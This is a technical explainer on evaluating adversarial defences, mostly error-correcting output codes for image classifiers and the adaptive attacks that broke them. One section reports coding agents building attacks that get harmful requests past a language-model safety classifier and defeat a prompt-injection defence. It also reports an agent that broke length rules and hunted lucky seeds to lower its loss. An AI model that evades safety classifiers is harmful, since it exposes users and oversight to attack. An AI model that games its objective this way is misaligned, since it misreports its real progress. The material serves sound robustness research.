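where h(x) is the list of activations at some layer inside the network. If the two lists are nearly equal, everything that the defence computes from that layer onwards comes out nearly the same as for the clean image x*. That includes the predicted class and any detector's statistics. The generative classifier had such a detector, which rejected images with unusual class probabilities. Minimising the detector's score directly was slow and didn't work. Matching the features of a clean image from another class fooled the classifier and detector together on every CIFAR-10 image.

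This attack would not work against a detector that examines the raw pixels. Matching is also much harder against networks with adversarial training, because an attacker can't easily move their internal activations to those of another class.

### Three ways past a detector and a corrector

Suppose a system has a classifier, a detector and a corrector. The detector computes a suspicion score D(x) for each input x. If D(x) is at most a threshold τ, the system returns the classifier's output f(x). Otherwise, the corrector produces a repaired version C(x) and measures the size of the repair, R(x). If R(x) is at most a limit ρ, the system returns f(C(x)). Otherwise, it rejects the input.

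An attacker can avoid detection, overload the corrector so that the system rejects the input, or make the corrector return a wrong answer. The five-bit repetition code allows all three when the decoder corrects up to one error and otherwise rejects the input. In the table, a(x) = τ − D(x) is positive if the detector passes the input, b(x) = ρ − R(x) is positive if the system accepts the repair, and m is the margin loss.

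| Route | Score to maximise | Flips needed on 11111 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid detection | min( a(x′), m(x′) ) | 5 (the string becomes 00000, a valid codeword) |
| Overload the corrector | min( −a(x′), −b(x′) ) | 2 (no codeword is within one flip, so the decoder rejects) |
| Make the corrector choose wrongly | min( −a(x′), b(x′), m(C(x′)) ) | 4 (the decoder "repairs" 10000 to 00000) |

Each score is consistent because it is positive only if every condition for that route holds. A sum of the terms would not be consistent, because an image with m = 5 and a = −1 would score 4 even though the detector has flagged it. The joint objective for an attacker who wants a wrong answer is the larger of the scores for avoiding detection and for misleading the corrector, with x′ kept within the budget. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service can also use the overload score. In practice it is easier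 to attack each route separately and keep whatever succeeds, as a multi-targeted attack does with classes.

If the system never rejects, the limit ρ disappears, and an overloaded corrector returns a wrong answer instead of giving up.

The gradient of the minimum comes only from whichever condition is furthest from holding, so the search can alternate between fooling the classifier and evading the detector without doing both at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the ten detectors in stages, moving on to the detector once the classifier predicted the target class by a small margin. The attacker adds BPDA if D or C involves rounding, and EOT if either involves random choices.

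### Scoring a system that can reject

Rejection complicates the scoring. Suppose that a system has a classifier and a detector but no corrector, and that the defender has set the threshold on separate clean images so that the false-positive rate is 5%. A tester runs two attacks on 1,000 test images, with these invented results:

| Attack | Right answer | Rejected | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
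| None | 920 | 50 | 30 |
| Aimed at the classifier only | 20 | 900 | 80 |
| Aimed at the classifier and the detector | 290 | 80 | 630 |

If all the images rejected under attack had fooled the classifier, a tester who runs only the attack on the classifier can truthfully report that the detector caught 900 of the 980 images that fooled the classifier, or 92%. The joint attack fools the classifier on only 710 images, but the system gives 630 wrong answers, compared with 80 under the attack on the classifier alone.

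The system's score depends on whether a rejection counts as harm. If only wrong answers count, the system is safe on 92% of images under the attack on the classifier and on 37% under the joint attack, so its score is at most 37%. If the system has to answer, as the controls of a vehicle might, a rejection is a failure too. The cruder attack on the classifier is then the stronger one, leaving 2% of images with a right answer, compared with 29% under the joint attack. A developer should say which score applies before running any attack.

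A defender can always reduce the number of wrong answers by lowering the detector's threshold, and a detector that rejects everything gives none. Comparing defences therefore makes sense only at the same false-positive rate. The tester also has to repeat the attack whenever the threshold changes, because a white-box attacker knows the threshold and only needs to stay just below it.

### An adaptive attack can still be the wrong one

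An attack on a randomised ensemble can follow the standard advice and still give misleading results. The defender trains several classifiers and picks one at random for each input, using classifier i with probability αᵢ. Since there are only a few classifiers, an attacker can compute the average loss exactly and run PGD on it. This adaptive PGD is EOT without sampling error. Pinot and colleagues used it in 2020 and reported that a randomised pair of networks was about 15 points more robust than a single network with adversarial training.

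Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that this attack can miss perturbations that would fool the system. In an invented example, an input has two coordinates, and the attacker may move it by a total distance of 1. Classifier A fails if the first coordinate moves by more than 0.8, and classifier B fails if the second one does. The defender picks A or B by coin toss. Moving the full distance along the first coordinate fools A, so the system is wrong half of the time. Moving diagonally, by 0.71 in each coordinate, fools neither. But the average logistic loss is about 0.65 for the diagonal move and 0.58 for the move that fools A, so an attacker who maximises average loss would choose the diagonal move, even with a perfect optimiser.

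Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, deals with the classifiers one at a time. For each, it approximates the classifier by a linear one near the current input and estimates the direction and distance to the nearest decision boundary. It then adds a step in that direction, large enough to cross the boundary if the budget allows, and rescales the total to fit the step limit. It judges the step by the ensemble's expected accuracy, not its average loss, and keeps it only if that accuracy doesn't rise. For two-class linear classifiers that were all right to begin with, they proved that ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation exists, though not necessarily the most damaging one.

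On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a randomised pair of small ResNet-20 networks kept 61.1% accuracy under adaptive PGD and 40.7% under ARC. The adversarially trained network in the pair kept 45.7% under PGD when used alone, so the pair was worse than one of its own networks. The same reversal appeared in all five network designs tested. Under ARC, the defender did best by using the adversarially trained network every time.

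Adding ten random restarts, the usual remedy for a failed attack, did not strengthen adaptive PGD. The measured accuracy rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%. Restarts find perturbations with a higher average loss, but here a higher loss didn't mean a stronger attack.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a modified version of ARC that is considerably more effective when the defender uses all classifiers equally often. It also tests a stronger adaptive PGD, which averages the classifiers' probabilities instead of their losses.

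### Whether machines can do the adapting

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that "no automated tool" could evaluate defences comprehensively. They argued that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Their example was AutoAttack, a package of several attacks that need no tuning, which was then the best automatic test for image classifiers. It had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it succeeded only partly where the hand-made attacks succeeded completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject inputs.

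AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, whereas a language-model agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. Two of the researchers behind the 2020 claim later helped to test how well this works in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which collected 75 image defences, 51 from real research code and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent received the code, the budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

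The agent worked in four steps, so its results show where it got stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code, it got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and the full iterative attack broke 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it replaced an awkward step with a made-up gradient unrelated to the defence. It also failed on all 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, a failure that has more to do with obsolete software than with security. Giving the agent the paper as well as the code didn't help.

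In the July 2025 version, Carlini and colleagues reported that their best ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4, the strongest model they tested alone, broke 30% and 79%. All of these models are now old, so the figures don't measure what agents can do today.

By early 2026, agents were improving the attack algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents 33 published algorithms that search for a string of text to make a language model produce a chosen output. The agents wrote new versions, tested them with a fixed amount of computation and repeated the process without human help. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model used as a detector, which labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best published algorithm got 48% of 40 harmful test requests past it. In two independent runs, the agents' best algorithms got 75%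 and 80% past it.

The agents also attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to ignore instructions hidden in outside text. The agents' best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published algorithm succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. The agents had developed theirs on unrelated models, with random outputs as targets. Most of the improvement came from recombining known ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse when it started with only one published algorithm instead of all 33, even though it could search the internet.

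In both experiments, people had already chosen the loss function, and the agents only had to optimise it better. Many of the failures in 2020 came from the choice of loss. In one of the agents' runs, once the agent had stopped finding real improvements, it made its string longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds. This lowered the loss on its training example but didn't help on the test requests. An agent that does this will also optimise an inconsistent loss, so somebody still has to check that success is measured on the complete defence.

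Other tools from 2026 measure the attack's success directly. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a program that generates attacks on language models, and keeps or undoes each change according to the score. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically adapts attacks on agents that read untrusted text, and applies them to ten defences. Five of these had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted attacks got through all five except Progent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks separately for each defence, with up to ten rounds of feedback and no access to the defence's internals.

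Developers of defences have started to use such tools on their own work. For *APEX* (2026), a defence for language-model agents, GPT-5.4 generated the attacks with three open-source tools. Each attack was optimised against one defence before the final test. This approach is a much better default than a fixed list of old attacks, and *Claudini* argues that testing against attacks written by agents should be the minimum for any new defence.

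People no longer have to design every adaptive attack by hand. However, an automated tool has the same weakness as a fixed attack if developers tune a defence until that tool fails. An agent's failure to break a defence is stronger evidence that the defence is robust if the same agent has already broken similar defences with known weaknesses.

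## Class labels as codewords, and the attacks that broke them

In 2019, Verma and Swami published a defence that represents class labels as codewords, and two research groups broke it the following year. One group removed a numerical fault that had stopped standard attacks from working. The other wrote a new loss function to fit the structure of the code.

### From one output per class to one codeword per class

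An ordinary ten-class classifier has ten outputs and learns to produce 1000000000 for the first class, 0100000000 for the second, and so on, a scheme called one-hot encoding. Any two of these strings differ in two positions, so the code has a minimum distance d of 2 and can't correct any errors.

In the 1990s, Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, gave each class a codeword and trained a separate yes-or-no function for every bit. This design is called an error-correcting output code (ECOC). One of their codes has 15 bits for the ten handwritten digits. The first function was trained to separate even digits from odd ones, and the second to separate 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9 from the rest. To classify an image, they ran all 15 functions and picked the digit whose codeword was nearest to the resulting string. The code has d = 7, so the answer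 is right even if three of the 15 functions are wrong.

Dietterich and Bakiri wanted better accuracy on new examples, not protection from attackers. They compared learning to sending the class label over a noisy channel, where the noise comes from a small training set, poorly chosen input features and flaws in the learning algorithm. The codes made decision trees and the small neural networks of the time more accurate on a range of tasks.

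They also stated that this works only if the codewords are far apart and the functions for the different bits make different mistakes. If two bits split the classes in the same way, or in exactly opposite ways, a learning algorithm will tend to get both wrong on the same examples, and the code can't correct many errors at once. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore chose codes in which no two columns were alike or complementary.

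### Hadamard codewords and a soft decoder

Verma and Swami brought output codes to deep image classifiers and tested them against adversarial attacks. They took their codewords from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the positions. The usual way to build one is to start with a single +1 and keep doubling: place a copy of the table to the right, another below, and a third with all its signs reversed in the remaining corner. Two doublings give four codewords of four bits:

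| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| A | + + + + |
| B | + − + − |
| C | + + − − |
| D | + − − + |

Any two rows of an N-bit Hadamard code differ in N/2 bits, which is close to the maximum for any code. Plotkin's bound limits the minimum distance between M codewords of N bits to ⌊(N/2) · M/(M − 1)⌋. For ten classes, the limit is 8 with 16 bits and 17 with 32 bits, and the Hadamard codes reach 8 and 16. A nearest-codeword decoder could therefore correct up to three wrong bits out of 16, or seven out of 32.

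The network produces one logit per bit, and the function tanh squeezes each logit into the range from −1 to 1. The probability of class k is

p(k) = max(tanh(z) · C_k, 0) / Σᵢ max(tanh(z) · Cᵢ, 0),

where z is the list of N logits and C_k is the codeword of class k. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products. This sum, the correlation, is N if the outputs match the codeword perfectly and −N if every bit is the opposite. The max sets negative correlations to zero so that no class gets a negative probability.

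Suppose the four-bit network's outputs after tanh are 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and −0.9. The correlations with A, B, C and D are 0.1, 0.3, 3.3 and −0.1, so class C gets a probability of 3.3/3.7, or 89%. If an attacker changes the third output from −0.7 to 0.7, class C still has the highest correlation, but its probability drops to 37%. An attack that changes too few bits therefore leaves the classifier with low confidence, which Verma and Swami hoped to use as a warning.

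Choosing the class with the highest correlation is the same as choosing the nearest codeword, because the squared distance from the list of outputs o to codeword C_k is ‖o‖² + N − 2(o · C_k), which shrinks as the correlation grows. Tramèr and colleagues describe the decoder in terms of distance, but their formula has arg max where it should have arg min, so it gives the farthest codeword instead of the nearest.

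Verma and Swami also split the bits equally among four networks with no shared parameters, so each network in the 32-bit version has eight outputs. They used the first ten rows of the matrix as codewords for the ten classes and left it to future work to check how similar the columns were. The usual construction gives fairly similar columns. In the 16-bit matrix, bits 2 and 10 are identical for the first eight classes and differ only for the last two. The same is true of bits 3 and 11, and so on. The networks therefore learn several pairs of nearly identical tasks, which Dietterich and Bakiri had warned against.

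### Three arguments for robustness

Verma and Swami gave three reasons why the design should resist attack, the first being that it makes confident wrong answers harder to produce. With one-hot labels, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and two classes get similar probabilities only if their logits are nearly equal. If a two-class network has logits of 6 and −6, an attacker who raises only the second logit, to 12, gets a probability of 99.8% for the wrong class. If the decoder instead squeezes each logit into the range from 0 to 1 and compares the results, both classes end up close to 50%. To get a confident wrong answer, the attacker also has to push the first logit down.

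The next argument, from coding theory, is that spacing the codewords further apart forces the attacker to change the image more, provided the logits are no more sensitive to the pixels than before.

Finally, the separate networks make errors less correlated. Gradient attacks move the input in the direction that increases the loss fastest, which often changes many logits together. If different networks compute the bits, there may be no single direction that flips several of them.

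One of the paper's reviewers doubted the argument about confidence (NeurIPS, 2019). The reviewer wrote that the important thing is where the logits of real inputs fall, not the size of the uncertain region in itself. If the logits vary too widely, the classifier will be overconfident. The reviewer also objected that the decoder's last layer amplifies changes more than a one-hot layer would, which might cancel the benefit of the longer distances. Adversarial examples also exist even for problems with only two classes, for which there are no interesting codes.

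The results on CIFAR-10 looked much better than those objections would suggest. Verma and Swami ran PGD at ε = 0.031 on all of these models:

| Model | Clean images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, one-hot labels | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| Single network, 16-bit Hadamard code | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| Separate networks, one-hot labels | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| Four networks, 16-bit Hadamard code | 88.8% | 51.5% |
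| Four networks, 32-bit Hadamard code | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| Four networks, 64-bit Hadamard code | 89.6% | 60.1% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% |

The 32-bit version beat the adversarially trained network by ten points, although it was not trained on attacked images. It was also smaller, with 2.6 million parameters against 45.9 million, and more accurate on clean images. Neither the code nor the separate networks helped much alone, but together they appeared to add more than 40 points.

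During review, one referee asked for results on CIFAR-10 and for a stronger attack than PGD. Verma and Swami added both. The new attack, which ranked near the top of a public list of attacks on the networks of Mądry and colleagues, lowered the 32-bit version's accuracy to 53.9%, compared with 44.7% for the adversarially trained network. Two of the three reviewers raised their scores. However, the attack was designed for a different defence, so it was a non-adaptive test of this one. None of the published reviews asked for an attack on the decoder.

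### A numerical fault in the decoder

Verma and Swami had also plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget, as evaluation guides recommend. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply around ε = 0.5, as they expected, because that budget is enough to turn every image plain grey. They saw this drop as crucial evidence that their defence was not masking gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve. It showed nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, although guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. The attack had therefore missed an obvious solution for roughly 30% of the images. The curve came from 200 test images, too few for a precise estimate, but sampling error could not explain a gap that large.

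They found the reason in the code. Each network's outputs went through an S-shaped function (they call it a sigmoid, and tanh is one of that family). The program then took the logarithm of the combined result and passed it to softmax, and the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. In exact arithmetic, the steps after the first logarithm change nothing, because softmax undoes the logarithm:

exp(log p(k)) / Σᵢ exp(log p(i)) = p(k), since the probabilities add up to 1.

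On a computer, this chain causes trouble in at least two places. The first is the derivative of tanh(z), which is 1 − tanh²(z). For a logit of 10, tanh is about four billionths below 1, which rounds to exactly 1 in the usual single precision. The computed derivative is then zero, so the attack gets no information about how to change that bit, whether it is right or wrong.

The other problem comes from Verma and Swami's deliberate choice of codewords that have zero correlation with one another, the rows of a Hadamard matrix. When the outputs match one codeword exactly, every other class gets a probability of exactly zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Adding a small constant avoids this, but the gradient then depends on the constant as much as on the image. The problem arises from the order of the network's components, although Verma and Swami had argued that masked gradients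 were unlikely to be the main source of robustness because the components were all standard.

To get useful gradients, Tramèr and colleagues removed the S-shaped function at the end of each network and the logarithm in the step that combines the networks' outputs. The score of class k is then S_k = z · C_k, the correlation of the raw logits with the codeword. They also replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which compares the scores of two classes, much like the margin loss. If y is the right class and k is the strongest wrong class, the attack tries to raise S_k − S_y. The derivative of this difference with respect to each logit is 2 or −2 where the two codewords differ and 0 elsewhere, so the gradient no longer vanishes when a network is confident about its bit.

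PGD on the simplified model lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to under 20% at ε = 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues then ran a multi-targeted attack with five random starting points for each of the nine wrong classes, or up to 45 runs of 100 steps per image. They counted a success at any step, not only the last. Accuracy fell to under 5%, below the 7.0% that Verma and Swami had measured for a plain network, although the plain network had faced a much weaker attack.

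Most of the reduction in robust accuracy came before the 45 runs, so the defence had mainly relied on the broken gradients. The later steps still matter, because a tester who stopped after the first repair would have credited the code with up to 20% robust accuracy.

The simplified score sums the raw logits, so it can pick a different class from the real decoder, which applies tanh to each logit first. Suppose two 16-bit codewords differ in eight positions, and seven of those bits favour the right class with a logit of size 3 each, while the eighth favours the wrong class with a logit of 25. The raw sum favours the wrong class by 25 to 21. Tanh limits the large logit to 1, so the real decoder favours the right class by almost 7 to 1. An attack on the raw sum can seem to succeed after flipping a single bit, so a tester has to check each image on the original classifier.

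### A loss for the least satisfied bit

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, avoided sums over the bits. They also set a harder goal than Tramèr and colleagues, who accepted any wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues picked a target class for each image at random and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier returned that class.

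They began with a standard attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017. It has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier return target t, by minimising

‖δ‖₂ + λ · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x + δ) − z_t(x + δ), −c ).

The first part keeps the change small. The second part is the lead of the strongest other class over the target, and it stops falling once the target leads by a margin c. (Zhang and colleagues print c without the minus sign that a positive margin requires.) The weight λ balances the two parts, and the attack searches for the best λ by raising it after each failure and lowering it after each success.

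With an output code, the logits stand for bits instead of classes, so this loss no longer measures success. Replacing each zᵢ with the class's correlation, ρ_k = tanh(z) · C_k, fixes that, but the tanh distorts which bits the attack works on. The derivative of the correlation with respect to a bit's logit contains the factor 1 − tanh²(z), which is 0.79 for an undecided bit with a logit of 0.5 and 0.01 for a bit firmly against the target with a logit of 3. The attack therefore gives the undecided bit about 80 times as much weight, although the firm bit's logit has to move further.

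Zhang and colleagues instead minimised

‖δ‖₂ − λ · min( minᵢ 2tᵢzᵢ(x + δ), c ),

where tᵢ is the i-th bit of the target's codeword, +1 or −1. The product tᵢzᵢ is positive if the bit has the sign that the target needs and negative if it doesn't. The inner minimum picks out the bit that is furthest from what the attacker wants.

If this minimum is positive, the attack must have succeeded. Every product tᵢ · tanh(zᵢ) is then positive, so the target's correlation is the sum of the absolute values of all the outputs. Any other class's codeword differs from the target's in at least one place, so its correlation is the same sum with at least one term subtracted instead of added, which makes it smaller. The loss is stricter than the decoder, because the target can win while some of its bits are still wrong. The attack therefore checks the classifier's answer at every step and keeps the smallest perturbation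 that has worked so far.

This loss gives the full gradient of the worst bit, however confident that bit is, because it uses the logits before tanh. Once that bit improves enough, another becomes the worst, and the attack moves on to it. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that they could change one output bit while leaving the others almost unchanged, which they attributed to training the bits separately. An attacker can therefore work on one bit without undoing the change to the previous one. Verma and Swami had relied on independent bits to deprive attackers of a direction that changes many logits at once, but an attack that changes one logit at a time doesn't need such a direction. If the network's outputs all depended heavily on one another, the attack might keep going back and forth between bits.

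### Results on three tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on GTSRB (traffic signs), CIFAR-10, and MNIST (handwritten digits). They used 16-bit Hadamard codes for the two ten-class tasks and a 32-bit code for 32 classes of traffic signs, and attacked 300 images per task. To give the defence its best chance, they used a separate branch for each bit instead of one for each group of bits.

The table shows the results with their strongest settings and no extra margin. The number after each success rate is the typical change to a colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

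| Task | New attack on the coded network | Adjusted standard attack on the coded network | Standard attack on a one-hot network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, 32 bits | 93.3%, 2.9 steps | 42.3%, 2.8 steps | 81.5%, 1.9 steps |
| CIFAR-10, 16 bits | 98.6%, 3.1 steps | 92.6%, 3.6 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| MNIST, 16 bits | 72.3%, 19.5 steps | 57.6%, 24.5 steps | 78%, 13.9 steps |

Zhang and colleagues report distortion as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher means less visible change. The table gives the equivalent root-mean-square change in steps. For example, the new attack on CIFAR-10 had a PSNR of 38.41 dB, or about 3.1 steps.

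Under the new attack, fooling the coded networks took changes about 1.2 times as large as fooling a plain one-hot network on CIFAR-10, 1.4 times on MNIST and 1.5 times on GTSRB. The comparison is rough, because each average covers a different set of successful attacks and the two networks were attacked with different losses. But it suggests that output codes make the attacker's work somewhat harder, though Zhang and colleagues called the gain in security minor. On colour images, a typical change of three steps is still hard to see.

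Their coded networks differed from the 2019 defence. They had a shared block of six layers, with ten further layers for each bit, and all the branches started from a single trained network. The four networks of Verma and Swami had no layers in common. Shared layers may have made the bits easier to attack together, so the results don't transfer exactly to the original design. Tramèr and colleagues did attack that design.

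The results also depend heavily on how long the attack runs. With five search steps for λ and 100 iterations each, the adjusted standard attack succeeded on only 7.0% of the traffic signs. A tester who stopped there could have reported that the code blocked 93% of attacks. With ten search steps, 2,000 iterations and a larger starting weight, the same attack reached 42.3%, and the new one 93.3%. The standard attack's success rate more than doubled at the last increase in effort, so 42.3% may not be its limit.

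On MNIST, weak attack settings even made the undefended network look far safer than the coded one. With 100 iterations, the standard attack fooled the undefended network on 1.5% of images and the coded network on 26%. With 2,000 iterations, it fooled the undefended network on 78% and the coded network on 57.6%. At the strongest settings, the new attack took about 800 seconds per image on a single graphics card from 2018, and the standard attack took about 1,000.

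### Why a longer code hindered the standard attack more

The gap between the two attacks was six points on CIFAR-10 but 51 points on GTSRB. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the longer codewords of the traffic-sign network. Any two of its codewords differ in 16 positions instead of 8, so the attacker has to flip at least eight bits to tie with the correct class, compared with four in the shorter code. The adjusted standard attack sums over all the bits, and the bits furthest from the target's values contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The more of these bits the attack has to flip, the more often it will stall before the network predicts the target class.

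The new loss doesn't weaken in this way. Each extra bit gives the attack one more bit to flip, but the gradient for that bit is as strong as if it were the only one. The perturbation also grows slowly with the number of bits. Suppose that flipping each bit takes a change of size a, and that the changes for different bits are orthogonal in pixel space. Flipping n bits then takes a change of size a√n, so doubling the number of bits increases the perturbation by a factor of only about 1.4.

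Results from a third attack suggest that the sum over the bits matters as well as tanh. Zhang and colleagues used Layerwise Origin-Target Synthesis (LOTS), a feature-matching attack, to push all of an image's logits towards those of real images from the target class. LOTS works before tanh, so its gradients don't vanish on firm bits, but its success rate on GTSRB was only 42%, almost the same as the adjusted standard attack's. Both attacks add up the errors of all the bits, so they can make progress on many easy bits while leaving the hard ones unsolved. LOTS did about as well as the new attack on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on MNIST.

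The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of code length. GTSRB also has more classes, and its classifier mislabelled only 1.28% of clean images, compared with 13.9% on CIFAR-10. Even the one-hot network was harder to attack on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers would have to train codes of several lengths on the same task and attack each with both losses.

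### Confident wrong answers

Verma and Swami also claimed that their classifier was often unsure when it was wrong. On CIFAR-10, the 32-bit version gave its top class less than 90% probability on 98.9% of random-noise images, compared with 40.4% for a plain network. Even if attackers could change the label, a system could reject low-confidence answers, so the decoder would detect errors as well as correct them.

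An attacker who knows about this can ask for confidence too. In the loss of Zhang and colleagues, the margin c controls it. The attack gains nothing more from a bit once 2tᵢzᵢ reaches c, so with c = 5 it tries to push every logit at least 2.5 in the target's direction, where tanh is about 0.99. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with five different margins and recorded the average probability that the classifier gave to the wrong target class:

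| Margin c | Success rate | Typical change (steps of 255) | Probability of the wrong target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0% | 3.0 | 0.546 |
| 1.5 | 87.6% | 3.4 | 0.824 |
| 2.5 | 86.3% | 3.6 | 0.923 |
| 4 | 85.1% | 4.0 | 0.981 |
| 5 | 82.7% | 4.3 | 0.993 |

Before the attack, the classifier gave the correct class an average probability of 0.908, so at the largest margin it was more confident in the attacker's class than it had been in the correct one. Reaching that margin required a perturbation about 40% larger and lowered the success rate by about five percentage points. The success rate at c = 0 is below the 98.6% reported earlier because these runs used fewer search steps and iterations.

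A confidence alarm can't work against such images. Suppose it rejects any answer with a probability under 0.9. The attacked images have an average probability of 0.993, so at most 7% of them can be at 0.9 or lower, and the alarm would miss at least 93%. Clean images have a lower average, so a higher threshold would probably reject many of them before it caught most of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that no threshold on the top probability could separate the two groups at c = 5.

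The adjusted standard attack could also produce confident mistakes, though less efficiently. Raising its margin from 0 to 15 increased the probability of the target class from 0.328 to 0.914 but reduced the attack's success rate from 62.3% to 42.3%. The uncertain region that Verma and Swami described exists, but an attacker can push the logits past it.

The same experiment helps answer a question that Tramèr and colleagues left as an exercise for their readers, which is whether the defence would be more robust if it rejected every input whose predicted bits didn't all match a codeword. Zhang and colleagues counted only images that reached the chosen margin, and any positive margin requires all 16 bits to have the target's signs. With c = 5, the attack therefore produced a perfect codeword for the wrong class on 82.7% of the images. The stricter rule would have accepted all of these, while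 rejecting some clean images with a single wrong bit. The attack has no fixed budget, so this result doesn't give a robust accuracy at ε = 0.031, but it shows that an image can match a codeword perfectly even after an attacker has changed it.

The 2019 results remain influential despite both attacks. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) still credited Verma and Swami with demonstrating improved adversarial robustness. Other researchers have changed the design. For example, Chou and Chen (2025) learned the codewords from data in *Contrastive ECOC*. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) used fully independent networks, one for each bit, and tested them with attacks modelled on those of Tramèr and colleagues.

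## What output codes still add under adaptive attack

The attacks of 2020 broke a design in which each network produced several bits of the codeword. They did not show whether a code would do better if its bits failed separately, as decoding requires. Philippon and Gagné tested this by giving each bit its own network and attacking the result in ten ways.

### One network per bit

Each bit classifier has 11 convolutional layers and a single output. For comparison, the researchers also built versions in which two or four bits share the first nine layers, much as in the original defence. They trained each bit with a hinge loss, which is zero once the bit's logit has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Training therefore does little to push logits to the very large values at which the gradient of tanh vanishes. The decoder picks the class by the same correlation as in 2019, but without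 the logarithm that had helped to mask gradients.

The codewords were drawn at random, and any that broke a set of rules were rejected. In the 16-bit code, two codewords must differ in at least eight positions. Each column must differ from every other column, and from the exact opposite of every other column, in at least three of the ten classes. These column rules exclude the near-duplicate tasks of the 16-bit Hadamard code, but they are weaker in the longer codes. With 64 bits, two columns need to differ in only one class.

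The researchers attacked 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 0.031, or with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. One attack took a single gradient step. Seven were 200-step versions of PGD that differed in the loss (cross-entropy or margin), whether the tanh stayed in the model during the attack, and which perturbation the attack returned. The other two were versions of the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack. The table shows the remaining accuracy under four of the measurements.

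| Model | Clean images | PGD, cross-entropy, final step | PGD, cross-entropy, last success kept | PGD, margin loss, last success kept | Stronger ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks, averaged | 90.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 16 bits, four per shared block | 88.5% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 16 bits, two per shared block | 87.5% | 18.6% | 7.1% | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| 16 bits, independent | 85.8% | 41.1% | 26.4% | 26.6% | 27.0% |
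| 32 bits, independent | 86.6% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| 64 bits, independent | 87.5% | 37.6% | 34.0% | 23.6% | 16.3% |

Standard PGD returns the image from its final step. When Philippon and Gagné made it return the last image that had fooled the classifier, the accuracy of the independent 16-bit code fell from 41.1% to 26.4%. On about 15% of images, the attack had found a perturbation that worked and then moved away from it. The change made no difference to the ordinary ensemble. The attack probably loses working perturbations more often against a code, because it needs several networks to be wrong at once, and a step that flips one bit can restore another. Each step could also move a pixel by a third of the budget, which makes it hard for the attack to converge.

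The choice of loss changed which code looked best. Under cross-entropy with the last success kept, accuracy rises with code length, from 26.4% to 34.0%. It falls from 26.6% to 23.6% under the margin loss, and from 27.0% to 16.3% under the ℓ2 attack. Someone who had run only the cross-entropy attack would have recommended the longest code. In coding theory, that code has less of an advantage than its length suggests, because the decoder can correct errors in only around a fifth of the codeword at all three lengths. A longer code helps only if the extra bits fail separately, and Philippon and Gagné suspect that the more similar columns prevented this.

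Adapting an attack can also make it weaker. The researchers removed the softmax from the ordinary ensemble of 16 networks in case it masked gradients, and accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 0.4% to 61.3%. This didn't mislead them because they ran ten variants and looked at the lowest result.

They also counted the wrong bits after each attack. When bits shared layers, the count most often equalled the full minimum distance, so the attacks had pushed the output all the way to another codeword. With independent networks, the counts moved towards the smallest number that can change the answer, which is four for the 16-bit code. This is direct evidence that independent networks make errors less correlated.

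### Attacked training images for each bit

Adversarial training can be combined with an output code in two ways. Song, Kang and Tay (2019), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, trained all the bit classifiers on the same attacked images, computed against the whole ensemble. Philippon and Gagné objected that such an image needs to fool only four of 16 classifiers. The other 12 may train on a perturbation that has little effect on them. Philippon and Gagné instead ran PGD against each classifier separately and trained it on the resulting images.

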